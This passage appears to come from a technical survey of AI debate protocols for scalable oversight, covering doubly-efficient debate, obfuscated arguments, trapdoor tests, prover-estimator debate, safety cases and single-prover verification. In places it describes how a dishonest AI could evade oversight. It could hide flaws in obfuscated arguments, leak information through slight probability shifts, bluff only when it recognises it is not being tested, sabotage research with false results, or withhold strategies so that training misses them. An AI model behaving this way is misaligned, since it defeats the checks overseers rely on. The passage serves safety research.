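The number of human answers grows with K² but not with T, so the protocol saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. The number can be large even when K is small. With the figures in the published proof, K = 1 allows A an error of up to 1/600, and the judge collects about 20 million answers to settle one dispute (192 × 150² × ln 100). Even a less cautious calculation gives about 270,000 answers to measure a rate near 75% that precisely. The theorem shows that human effort need not grow with the length of the task, but not that the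 effort is small. It also takes human judgement as the standard of correctness, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people get some of the questions wrong.

The tolerance for small errors also leaves a winning debater some freedom. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove that A can shift all its stated probabilities slightly in one direction with hardly any effect on its chance of winning. Over many steps, these shifts can reveal information about a question the judge never asked. For instance, a debater could correctly establish that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that hints that neglected maintenance is the cause. Holland and colleagues partly remedy this by letting B also challenge a persistent drift over a series of steps, which gives the judge more work.

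### Why obfuscation disappears, and at what price

A dishonest debater wins a recursive debate by leaving the flaw in a branch that nobody examines. In doubly-efficient debate, A has to write out every branch before B chooses which one to challenge. B can check them all because the computation has length T, which is short enough for the honest debater to carry out.

The diagram of the basic protocol is

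x → A → D → J → R

with further arrows from x to D and J, and from A to J. Here x is the task, A the full transcript and D the step that B names. Apart from the node for the task, this is the graph of the earlier example with 1,024 leaves. The arrows don't show what has changed, which is that the transcript is now short enough for B to check.

The order of moves has also changed. In a recursive debate, the dishonest debater chooses each split after seeing the opponent's latest challenge. Here it commits to a complete transcript in a single decision, so it cannot adapt to the challenge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues let both players use any program in their formal version of the game, and prove that the honest player has a winning program that runs in limited time. The honest side therefore wins whether or not we assume logical omniscience.

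Recursion alone does not cause obfuscation, which needs subclaims that the debaters cannot settle with the computation they have. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a warm-up protocol in which A states what the computation looks like halfway through, B picks the half it disputes, and they repeat this until one step remains. A computation of a million steps takes about 20 rounds. B always knows which half to dispute because it can run both halves and compare the results with A's claims, which takes about two million steps over the whole debate.

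Many useful arguments contain such subclaims when spelled out for a human. In their later paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the drawback of avoiding recursion with an AI system that writes software. Without recursion, the system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, it would have to explain only the parts that its opponent disputed.

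A solution that humans can check can be much longer than the system's own if the system has learned short cuts. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a problem that a language model solves in a handful of steps, using heuristics learned in training, but whose human-checkable solution is as long as the model's entire training dataset. The gap can be very wide even if human judgement is also a computation and any computation can simulate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown, because polynomials can be very large. For n = 10, the polynomial n¹⁰⁰ is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros.

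The theorems thus cover roughly the class of problems to which Barnes and Christiano feared debate would be limited, which is MA with human judgement added. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether an honest debater could be efficient without a human-checkable transcript of manageable length. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), Li, Xun and colleagues still described doubly-efficient debate as a solution for bounded debaters that covers only a limited class of problems.

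### Two oracles

The June 2024 post models the gap between human and machine reasoning by adding a second oracle. The first, H, again stands for human judgement. The second, D, stands for the AI's own heuristics, which both debaters can use. Either oracle may return a third answer, "I don't know". D can answer every question that H can, and some others. The model also assumes that anyone can expand a question for D into a longer series of steps that a human can check.

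Take an argument of t = 1,000 steps, each of which consults D, and suppose that each question for D expands into another 1,000 human-checkable steps. Writing out everything takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 steps. A two-level recursive debate should be much cheaper:

1. A writes out the 1,000 steps with D's answers.
2. B names a step that it says is wrong.
3. A expands that step into 1,000 human-checkable ones.
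4. B names one of these, and the judge checks it.

A writes only 2,000 steps in all. With a third level, it would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

Suppose A chooses questions to which D always returns "I don't know". A answers them all anyway, and exactly one of its answers is wrong. In the RSA example, A could claim that none of 1,000 ranges contains a factor. To be sure of finding the wrong answer, B may have to expand nearly all of them, which brings the total back to about 1,000,000 steps. Recursion then no longer helps B, though it still saves A the work of writing everything out. If B can take only 10,000 steps, it can expand ten answers and then guess among the rest, and it will find the wrong answer in about 11 debates out of 1,000.

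The post's definitions need a small correction. They require the expansion of a question to reproduce D's answer, which in this case would be "I don't know", but the count of a million steps makes sense only if the expansion reveals the true answer.

With that repair, the model can now mark an answer that would take a debater too many steps to derive. The modeller uses D to specify what the debaters can work out in one step, and counts the steps they need for everything else. Unlike the hidden node, this method keeps the flaw as a fixed property of A's text.

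### Planting a problem with a known answer

A's argument depends on claiming to know things A does not know, so the post proposes letting B test A's knowledge. B makes up a problem similar to those in the transcript, constructing it so that B already has the answer, and gives it to a fresh copy of A that has not seen the debate. Such a problem is called a *trapdoor* instance because its maker has a secret way to solve it.

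In the RSA example, B can multiply two primes it has chosen, such as 53 and 61, to get 3,233. A real test would need primes of hundreds of digits. If the copy claims that 3,233 has no factor between 30 and 56, B can refute it by naming 53. B may then move the debate to the planted problem, which it can win because it knows the answer. If the copy answers correctly, that counts as evidence that A can solve such problems, and B has to challenge a step of the original transcript. A copy that guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right about half the time, so a practical version would need several tests. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

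The test works only if B can produce problems together with their answers, even though D cannot solve such problems. A must also be unable to tell the planted problems from those that come up in real debates.

The fresh copy adds a decision to the modelled game. This decision belongs to the same debater as the transcript, but its only information link comes from the planted problem, with none from the original question or the transcript. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) developed the theory of such diagrams in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*. In their terms, an agent is *forgetful* if it does not remember an earlier observation or choice, and *absent-minded* if it does not know whether it has already made a decision, so that it has to use the same decision rule at two points.

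Their example of absent-mindedness is a driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart. The driver gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. Always leaving gives 0 and never leaving gives 1. Leaving with probability p at each exit gives an average of 4p(1 − p) + (1 − p)², which reaches its maximum of about 1.33 at p = 1/3.

The trapdoor test is meant to make A absent-minded in a similar way. If the copy cannot tell a test from a real debate, a policy that bluffs in debates will also bluff in tests, where B can expose it. But a network that recognises tests can bluff in debates and be honest in tests, even though both decisions come from the same policy.

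Gaps in memory can also leave a game without a Nash equilibrium. Fox and colleagues show this with a guessing game in which Bob chooses heads or tails in advance, forgets his choice, and must confirm it on the day. He loses if the two choices differ. If he tosses a coin both times, the choices differ half the time, and if he always picks the same side, his opponent learns to beat him. An equilibrium exists if Bob can randomise once at the start between complete plans. Copies of a debater could do the same only by sharing a random number, which fits badly with a rule that keeps them from communicating. Doubly-efficient debate avoids this difficulty because its theorems give the honest side an explicit strategy that works against any opponent, but nobody has proved such a theorem for the trapdoor protocol.

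### Problems that nobody can plant

For some hard problems, B cannot feasibly make trapdoor instances. The counterexample in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a text into a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Given a text x, the problem is to find a second text w such that the two together have a fixed fingerprint, such as n zeros. Anyone can check a proposed w with one calculation, but finding one takes about 2ⁿ attempts, or about 10³⁰ for n = 100. To plant such a problem, B would need a matching pair of x and w, and finding even one pair is just as hard. A could therefore base an argument on these problems without risk that B would test it with a planted one.

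Planting becomes easy with a slight change to the problem, which now specifies both x and a fingerprint y. The task is to find a w such that x and w together have the fingerprint y. B picks x and w at random, computes y, and keeps w secret. Without w, it is infeasible to tell this problem from one with a random y. B can plant this version because it can choose y after choosing w.

The post also considers a general way to get this freedom. For any x and w, a checking program either accepts w or rejects it, so w solves either the original problem or the one with the program's verdict reversed. If real debates contained both versions about equally often, B could choose x and w freely and pose whichever version w solves. But reversing the verdict can turn an easy problem into an intractable one. For example, a computer can quickly tell whether two points in a network are joined by a path of at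 most a given length, but there is no known efficient way to tell whether they are joined by a longer path that visits no point twice. Including both versions would therefore require bounded debaters to solve problems they cannot solve.

A reader of the post raised a more basic objection. The copy could answer "I don't know" to the planted problem. Even without having seen the debate, it would notice that it does not know the factors of the number in front of it, and it could behave differently from an A that had chosen the original number and knew its factors. Its answer would then be honest, but would prove nothing about the original argument.

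In their reply, the researchers accepted that the protocol needs a further assumption linking the difficulty of the two problems. Without it, repeated answers of "I don't know" would not be evidence that A cannot reliably answer the original questions either. They did not know how to state such an assumption in a useful form, so they could not make the protocol work. They said they already had a different protocol with better properties and would publish it soon.

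## Prover-estimator debate, 2025, and its corrected theorem of 2026

*Prover-estimator debate* appeared in June 2025. In earlier recursive debates, an honest opponent had to find the flaw in a false argument. In the new protocol, the opponent only has to state how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the debater who wrote the argument has to show where those probabilities are wrong. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compared an obfuscated argument to a program that puts all its logic into one giant function and probably has bugs that even its programmer could not locate.

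The first version of the main theorem contained an error. A version dated 23 July 2026 corrected it and changed some of the rules.

### The corrected rules

One debater, the *prover*, answers the question and splits claims into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities. The two agree in advance on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if all of them are", and on a number ρ (rho) of at least 1 that limits how fragile an argument may be. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the game then runs as follows:

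1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states a probability that the correct answer is yes. The system draws a yes or a no with that probability and pays the prover a small amount if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible pattern of true and false among the subclaims. With q subclaims there are 2^q patterns.
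4. The system draws one pattern from this distribution and applies the combining rule. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim to pursue. The estimator's probability for that subclaim on its own, called its *marginal* probability, is now the number in dispute, and the players return to step 2.
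6. After d splits, the prover names a direction one last time, and the judge checks the single remaining subclaim.

Number the rounds downwards, from d for the first split to 0 for the judge's check. Let pₖ be the estimator's probability for the claim under debate in round k, and let aₖ be 1 if the prover calls it too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. Let M(z) be 1 if the combining rule makes the claim true for the drawn pattern z, and 0 otherwise. The prover then receives

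ρ^(−k) · aₖ · (M(z) − pₖ)

in each round with a split, and a₀ · (verdict − p₀) after the judge's check, where the verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. The opening payment is ρ^(−(d+1)). The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Each round's stakes are ρ times those of the round before, so the judge's check carries the largest.

If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply the same probability that it gave for the main claim, the prover's reward for that round averages zero whichever direction it names. The prover can gain a reward on average only by predicting how the estimator will contradict itself or, at the end, the judge. In the last round, the judge reads material from a copy of the prover that has not seen the debate, so the prover cannot tailor that material to the branch that the debate followed.

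### Four leaves with probabilities

In the four-leaf game, where neither side knew which leaf was false, no rule for unrefuted claims gave both soundness and completeness. Under the new rules, a game with ρ = 4 and one split into four leaves that must all be true has an opening payment of 1/16, a stake of 1/4 for the split, and a stake of 1 for the judge's check.

The estimator knows that the claim is false and gives it a probability of 0. For the leaves, it reports that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each leaf has a marginal probability of 3/4 of being true. Every pattern it allows contains a false leaf, so the combining rule always makes the claim false. This agrees with the earlier probability of 0, and the prover earns nothing from the split.

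The prover now has to pick a leaf and name a direction. If it picks blindly and says "too low", it gains 1/4 three times in four, when the leaf is true, and loses 3/4 once, when the leaf is false. The average is

3/4 · 1/4 − 1/4 · 3/4 = 0.

Saying "too high" reverses the signs, and the average is still zero. The prover could instead have answered at the start that the claim is false. The draw from a probability of 0 would have matched that answer every time, for a reward of 1/16, so the prover gets less by lying than by telling the truth.

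A true claim with four true leaves tests the other guarantee, because an estimator could make the same report about it. This table gives the payments to an honest prover that knows the leaves are true.

| Estimator's report | Opening | Split | Judge's check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 100%, every leaf 100% | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Claim 0%, every leaf 100% | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Claim 0%, exactly one leaf false | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

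In the second row, the estimator's estimates contradict each other, and the prover gains at the split. In the third row, the estimates are consistent, but every leaf is true, so the prover gains 1/4 each time it says "too low". The estimator therefore loses least by telling the truth.

### Why the estimator can always be hard to exploit

The four-leaf report protects the estimator because the prover cannot tell it from the truth. The proof of soundness generalises this. Let g(x) be the correct pattern of answers to the subclaims for question x, and h(x) the distribution that the estimator reports. A *test* f is a function that takes the question, a pattern and the reported distribution, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The report is *indistinguishable* from the truth, to within δ, if every test f in some family satisfies

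|E[f(x, g(x), h(x))] − E[f(x, z, h(x))]| < δ,

where z is a random pattern from h(x) and the averages run over the questions used in training.

The prover's strategy supplies such tests, because its choice of leaf and direction is a small program that takes the report as input and outputs a bet on a difference between the report and the truth. If no such test succeeds by δ or more, the prover can earn at most about 2δ in any round.

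Brown-Cohen and colleagues build such a report by *online gradient descent*, a learning method that makes a small correction after each loss. In the four-leaf game, it would start with the same probability for each of the 16 patterns, which makes every leaf 50% likely to be true. A prover could exploit that by calling any leaf "too low", because a leaf is true three times in four. The method therefore moves some probability to the patterns in which that leaf is true, and rescales so that the probabilities still add up to 1. It then searches for another test that succeeds, such as a bet against the pattern in which all four leaves are true, and corrects for that. A standard theorem about this kind of learning implies that no test succeeds after at most on the order of 2^q/δ² corrections.

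The finished estimator consists of these corrections, each of which it recomputes by running the prover. If the prover can roughly predict where its arguments tend to fail, the corrections incorporate that prediction. The estimator never has to locate the flaw in a particular argument.

Nobody can carry out this construction in practice, because checking whether a test succeeds requires the correct answers to the subclaims, which may take exponential computation to obtain. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find it by other means. The protection also holds only on average over questions, so the estimator may be far off on a single question and lose.

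### Stability

Honest provers also need their arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot add up to a large error in the conclusion. Without stability, an estimator could tell a large lie about the main claim but spread it over many subclaims, so that it is only slightly wrong about each. The prover would then never find a large error to point at.

Let z* be the correct pattern of answers and zᵢ the answer to subclaim i. A split is stable with constant ρ if, for every distribution h that an estimator might report,

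|Pr[M(z) = 1] − M(z*)| ≤ ρ · maxᵢ |Pr[zᵢ = 1] − zᵢ*|,

where z is again a random pattern from h. The right-hand side contains only marginal probabilities. The estimator may correlate its errors however it likes, and the bound still has to hold.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with studies of a drug. Suppose eight of 12 studies correctly find that the drug works, and the rule is to conclude that it works if more than half of the studies support it. If an estimator gives each of the eight a probability ε of being wrong, the expected number of errors among them is 8ε. At least two must be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so the estimator can give that event a probability of at most 8ε/2 = 4ε. It can reach this limit by pairing off the eight studies and reporting that the two in each pair are either both right or both wrong, and that no two pairs are wrong at once, so ρ = 4.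 If all 12 studies were positive, six would have to be wrong, and ρ would be 2. With only seven positive studies, one error would overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 7.

The same calculation applies to a proof, where every step has to be right. If an estimator gives each of q true subclaims probability ε of being false, the expected number of errors is qε. The estimator can also report that no two errors occur together, and the conclusion is then false with probability qε by its estimates, so ρ = q. In the third row of the four-leaf table, the estimator did this with ε = 1/4, so its estimate for each leaf was off by 1/4 and its estimate for the conclusion was off by 1.

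Li and colleagues point out that stability is equivalent to *fractional block sensitivity*, a known quantity in complexity theory that measures how easily changes to groups of inputs can flip a function's output. They calculate that it is 4 for a majority vote with two thirds of the votes in favour, and contrast this with a claim that 50 papers out of 99 support, where one bad paper reverses the result.

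Stability explains how the payments protect an honest prover. Let eₖ be the distance between the estimator's probability in round k and the truth, which is 1 or 0. The honest prover always names the right direction and pursues the subclaim with the largest error. By stability, the report on the subclaims misstates the main claim by at most ρ · eₖ₋₁, so the prover's average payment in round k is at least

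ρ^(−k) · (eₖ − ρ · eₖ₋₁) = ρ^(−k) · eₖ − ρ^(−(k−1)) · eₖ₋₁.

In the sum over all rounds, the amount subtracted in each round cancels the first term of the next, and the judge's check offsets the last remaining term, e₀. That leaves ρ^(−d) · e_d, where e_d is the error in the estimator's opening probability. The opening payment adds ρ^(−(d+1)) · (1 − e_d) on average, so the total is at least ρ^(−(d+1)) whatever the estimator's opening error.

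### The theorem and its cost

In the main result, Theorem 6.1, the questions x are n bits long and come from a distribution μ. L(x) is the correct answer to x, and A(x) is prover A's answer. 𝒜 is the set of strategies available to the prover, for example all networks of a certain size. V is the prover's total payment in a debate with estimator B, and η is any small positive number. As before, d is the number of splits, q is the number of subclaims in each, and ρ is the stability constant.

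- *Completeness*: if some strategy in 𝒜 answers the question and all its subclaims correctly, and splits them with stability ρ, then an honest A in 𝒜 earns E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1) against every estimator, however large.
- *Soundness*: for every A in 𝒜, honest or not, there is an estimator B such that, on average over μ, E[V] ≤ Pr[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η. This B is a circuit with on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η² gates, and each gate may run A.

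Soundness does not require stability. A prover that defends a false claim with a fragile argument still earns almost nothing. A true claim may also lose if every argument for it is fragile, so instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe. A software agent, for instance, would have to supply enough tests that the case for its code survives doubts about any one of them.

Prover-estimator debate can reduce the number of debates that training needs. With q = 10 and d = 3, an argument has 1,000 leaves, and an opponent that picks branches at random finds a single flaw about once in 1,000 debates. For stable arguments, the protocol lowers that number to about ρ^d, which is 64 when ρ = 4. In a proof, ρ = q, so the number is still 1,000 and the protocol gains nothing over picking at random.

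This saving requires more computation from the estimator. Its report covers every pattern of answers, and for q = 10 the factor 2^(3q) is about a billion. Soundness also means little unless η is smaller than the honest prover's guaranteed 1/ρ^(d+1), which makes 1/η² larger than ρ^(2(d+1)), or 65,536 in the example. The whole bound comes to roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ runs of the prover for each bit of the question, far more computation than writing out all 1,000 leaves would take.

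Deeper arguments do not reverse this for the same q and ρ, because 16^d grows faster than 10^d. The bound can fall below the size of the full tree only if ρ² is less than q. With ρ = 4, each split needs at least 17 subclaims, and 2^(3·17) is already about 2 × 10¹⁵. The theorem therefore establishes an advantage only for extremely large arguments. But the bound comes from one construction, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small an estimator could be. A trained estimator might be much smaller.

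### The error in the first version

In the 2025 version, the estimator went through the subclaims in order and gave each a probability conditional on the answers drawn for the earlier ones. The definition of stability also used small changes in conditional probabilities, whereas the corrected definition uses marginal probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, the last three names on the 2026 version, with finding and fixing the error.

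The choice matters when an estimator treats errors as linked. Suppose that all 12 drug studies are sound, but the estimator reports a 10% chance that they all share one fatal fault. Each study's marginal probability is off by only 0.1. But if the first study is drawn as false, the estimator gives the second a conditional probability of 0, which is off by 1. A definition that considers only small changes in conditional probabilities excludes this report, even though an estimator can make it. Nine times in ten, the draw makes every study sound, and the prover sees conditional probabilities of 0.9 for the first study and 1 for the others.

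In this example the conclusion and each study are all off by 0.1. An estimator can always link its errors in this way, so with marginal probabilities ρ is at least 1 for any argument whose conclusion depends on its subclaims. The first theorem assumed a constant of 1/2, which would have made errors shrink at every level. The correction also raised the exponential factor in the estimator's size from 2^(2q) to 2^(3q).

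Brown-Cohen and Irving argued in 2025 that any argument becomes stable if each claim at the bottom has enough independent evidence. They proposed deciding each such claim by a majority vote over its evidence, the method John von Neumann used to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Under the corrected definition, voting does not make a proof more stable. Suppose a proof has ten steps that must all be right, each backed by three pieces of evidence. Two bad pieces for the same step overturn the conclusion, so ρ = 30/2 = 15, which is worse than the 10 for the steps alone. The evidence may be independent, but an estimator can still report that the pieces fail in pairs. Independent evidence still helps where the conclusion itself depends on a vote, as in the drug example.

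### The redrawn game

For a single split, and leaving out the opening statements, the diagram is

S → E → C → J → R

where S is the prover's split, E the estimator's report, C the prover's choice of subclaim and direction, J the judge's verdict and R the prover's reward. Further arrows run from E and C to R, and from S to C and J.

In the judge-centred diagram, every path from the statements to the rewards passes through the verdict. Here the arrow from E to R bypasses the verdict, because the system can calculate whether the estimator's probabilities agree with each other. The debaters' roles are also no longer symmetric, since the prover makes every claim and chooses every branch while the estimator only reports probabilities.

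The report E is a new kind of move that replaces the opponent's choice of a leaf. An unlimited estimator would report the false leaf as certainly false, so the dishonest prover would earn nothing. A bounded estimator reports 3/4 for each leaf, but a prover that picks blindly still earns nothing on average. The result for a false claim therefore no longer depends on logical omniscience.

The theorem needs the prover to be the leader in a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where the leader commits to a strategy and the other player chooses a best reply, because the construction builds the estimator by running a fixed prover. Suppose instead that the estimator leads and always reports 3/4 for each of the four leaves, and the prover responds by writing arguments in which leaf 2.1 is the false one 40% of the time. By always picking leaf 2.1 and calling it "too high", the prover earns 0.4 · 3/4 − 0.6 ·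 1/4 = 0.15 on average, more than twice the 1/16 for an honest answer. An estimator that chose its strategy after the prover would report 60% for that leaf and 80% for each of the others, which would bring the prover's average back to zero. In a second theorem, Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that in every approximate equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover answers nearly all questions correctly, provided that stable and answerable splits exist. The arrows of an influence diagram show the order of moves within a debate, but not which player commits to a strategy first.

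The diagram also needs to come with the sets of permitted strategies, because the estimator's strategies are circuits that can run the prover's. In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, a reader called Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the four-leaf game, such a prover would pick the false leaf, call it "too high" and earn 3/4 for defending a false claim. Irving answered that both players have the same heuristics in this setting, as when they are copies of one model. He thought that if the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context, the prover should not be able to hide a flaw from it. He accepted that this fails if the prover is a much stronger or very different model.

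The judge remains a weak point, because the last check has the highest stakes. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, imagined a judge who always finds gloomy claims improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks among them, so it could steer the debate towards the ones this judge gets wrong. The estimator would then lose by contradicting either the judge or itself. Irving replied that debate only speeds up the evaluation of an argument that people could in principle check in full. If people's judgements are systematically biased, even the full check may give a bad result, which he called a big issue.

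### Barnes's doubts

Beth Barnes, who had reported the original problem, also commented on the post. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change. The July 2026 version keeps the title, though its abstract refers to mitigating the problem.

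Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked Barnes for her reasons. He wondered whether she had already seen obfuscation as a threat only to completeness, or doubted the practical value of a proof that a small estimator merely exists. She replied that she had always thought of it as a completeness problem, since one can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The problem she had posed in 2020 was how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and she did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post.

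The definition of stability supports her. The honest argument in the RSA example was a proof that a primality test is reliable, and it fails if one step is wrong. When a reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes answered that the definition excluded proofs and any other argument in which errors can accumulate. The corrected definition allows such arguments, with ρ = q, but gives them no benefit. Irving added that the prover must also be able to answer its own subclaims. Without that requirement, one could rewrite a problem in an algebraic form that always supplies plenty of independent evidence but produces subclaims that nobody can answer.

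Barnes saw two broad reasons for hope. The first was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. She considered it plausible that her recipe for constructing them fails under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know, and that the debaters in her experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. The second was that a future protocol might recognise when debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. Debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly judge a proposed lemma about the primality test, but they have no such concepts for the ranges of possible factors. Irving agreed with her assessment. Pfau suggested a case where it is unclear what independent evidence would look like, in which a debater must convince a judge that a textbook proof used a particular theorem when the judge has not seen the proof.

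Sixteen months later, Li and colleagues showed how much a better protocol can achieve with the same kind of argument. In their protocol, Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob either shows that the split is more sensitive than the rules allow, in which case Alice loses, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. If eight of 12 studies supposedly support the drug and the drug does not work, at least two of the eight must be bad, so a random pick among them finds a bad one at least a quarter of the time. Over d rounds, the chance of picking a bad subclaim every time is at least ρ^(−d).

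Bob therefore needs no model of Alice and no distribution over 2^q patterns. The guarantees hold for each individual question, and honest play is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box needs at least on the order of ρ^d queries to find a flaw, where ρ is the value for the most stable way of splitting the claim. If a claim's only arguments are proofs, this means searching the whole tree. To do better on such claims, a protocol would need some structure in human judgement to exploit, which is close to what Barnes had asked for.

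### What a safety case would need

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what a developer could conclude from training with such a protocol. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues wrote it with the prover-estimator protocol in mind, shortly before that protocol appeared.

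The developer has to defend four claims: that training has come close to an equilibrium of the debate game, that the system makes few mistakes in any such equilibrium, that continued training keeps the error rate low during use, and that the setting can tolerate the errors that remain. The protocol has to establish the second claim for debaters with realistic computing power, so obfuscated arguments would break the case. A guarantee that holds only on average is enough, because the fourth claim allows for some mistakes. Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to give no answer where stability fails, so unstable questions should reduce safety only a little, but many of them would make the agent less useful.

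The first claim is harder to support. A model might avoid trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Training might then never reach the equilibrium, in which case the theorem would not apply. Buhl and colleagues propose freezing the prover and training the estimator further as one check. If the prover's reward hardly falls, this suggests that the prover was not holding back. The safety case also needs human judgements that reliably reward correct answers. Even a complete case would not rule out the leaks through honest transcripts that Holland and colleagues describe. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

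## Checking an argument without an opposing debater: results of 2026

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob picks a subclaim at random, which a judge could do without him. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, July 2026) drops the opponent altogether, and a single AI system, the prover, tries to convince the judge. Chen, Kalai and Xi object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth.

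### Why ordinary interactive proofs fail

The proof that one untrusted prover can settle any PSPACE problem for a weak judge turns logic into algebra. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes the product xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). These formulas give the right results for 0 and 1, but the judge can also evaluate them at other numbers, such as x = 5 and y = 7. A prover that lies has to defend a wrong polynomial. If the wrong polynomial and the right one both have degree 10 or less, they agree at ten values at most, so a judge who picks one of a million values at random will almost certainly see a difference.

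The method fails when a step depends on human judgement. A person can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but the judge would need that person's answer to a question in which some yes-or-no details have the value 5 or 7, and no such question exists. Databases are easier because, unlike a person's judgement, a table of entries can be extended to a polynomial that also has values for inputs that are not in the table. Chen and colleagues give a protocol for databases in which the judge looks up a single value.

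### When the result depends on every answer

Without algebra, the judge can only put questions to people and compare their answers with the prover's. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that, for any length t, there are t-step computations that no single-prover protocol can verify unless the judge makes on the order of t queries, about as many as running the whole computation would take. This holds even if the judge and prover can talk for many rounds, and even if the prover has limited computing power. They presented the result at a cryptography conference in December 2025.

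A chain of 1,000 judgements illustrates the reason. Suppose a claim is true only if people would answer yes to all of 1,000 questions, and they would answer no to exactly one, so the claim is false. The prover behaves just as an honest prover would if that answer were also yes. A judge who puts 100 of the questions to people has a 10% chance of including that one. In the other 90% of cases, the conversation is identical to one about a true claim, which the judge has to accept. Further conversation does not help, because everything the prover says is consistent with all 1,000 answers being yes.

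The proof models the black box as a function with random answers. Human judgements follow patterns that a protocol might be able to exploit, but the protocols discussed here do not.

An honest opponent who knows which link is bad avoids the limit by pointing the judge to that link. With cross-examination, the judge then reads log₂ s + 3 bits for a circuit of s gates, which gives the 23 bits for a million gates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that this is close to the minimum. If a function depends on all n bits of its input, the judge must read more than log₂ n bits of the input and the debate, or about 20 bits when n is a million. Letting the judge choose at random what to read lowers this bound by at most about three bits. These results do not show that the judge is protected against hidden flaws, because they assume all-powerful debaters. If the opponent has to guess which of a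 million steps is wrong, the judge still reads only 23 bits, but they almost always concern a correct step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the debaters have limited computation.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another way around the limit, in which whoever answers a question also signs the answer digitally. The judge can then check the signature without asking again. This could suit a laboratory that signs its test results. It saves little human effort, since a person still has to answer every question that the prover uses and sign each answer.

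### Robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computations they try to verify. A computation that asks people ℓ questions is *ε-robust* if, for every input, its output stays the same when up to εℓ of the answers change. When later questions depend on earlier answers, changing one answer may also change the questions that follow, but only the altered answer counts towards the limit of εℓ.

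A majority vote illustrates the condition. If 600 of 1,000 answers are yes, at least 100 must change before the yes side loses its majority, so the result withstands errors in 5% of the answers. If only 510 are yes, ten changes would remove the majority.

The prover writes out a list of all the questions and answers. Given this list, the rest of the computation is ordinary calculation, which the algebraic method can check. If the calculation is right and the result is still false, more than εℓ of the answers must be wrong. The judge picks k entries at random and puts those questions to people. The probability of missing every wrong answer is at most

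(1 − ε)^k.

For ε = 5%, the chance of missing every error is at most 36% with 20 checks, 13% with 40, and 1% with 90. Chen and colleagues use 2/ε checks, which is 40 here. The formula does not include the length of the list, so the 13% limit for 40 checks applies to a list of a billion answers as well as to a list of 1,000.

The theorem makes precise what Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020, that one can trust an argument if a random search would have exposed any flaw that made it wrong, even if nobody knows where the flaws are. But the theorem does not cover an obfuscated argument with one false leaf among 1,024, because that argument is not robust.

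Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes but, like the voting that Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed, does not help with long chains. If three people answer each of the 1,000 questions in a chain, a dishonest prover needs to misreport only two of the 3,000 answers, both to the same question. The judge then needs about 1,500 checks to find one of them, compared with about 1,000 when one person answers each question. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn this idea into a theorem.

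Spot checks can also reject honest provers. In the theorem, the honest prover can consult the oracle and so makes no mistakes, but a real AI system has to predict what people would say. If it is right 99% of the time, it passes all 40 checks only about 67% of the time. A practical judge would have to tolerate a few wrong answers and make more checks to compensate.

### Holding the prover to its answers

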